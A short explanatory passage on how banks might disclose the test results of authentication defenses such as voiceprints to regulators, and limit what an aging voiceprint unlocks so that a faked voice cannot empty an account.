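Publishing every result could point criminals to the weakest bank. A bank could instead give the detailed failure rates to its regulator and publish only the defense's expiry date and the type of test. If the replacement is late, the bank can still limit what the old defense gives access to. For example, it could let callers use a voiceprint only to hear their balance, so that someone who fakes the voice can't use it to empty the account.
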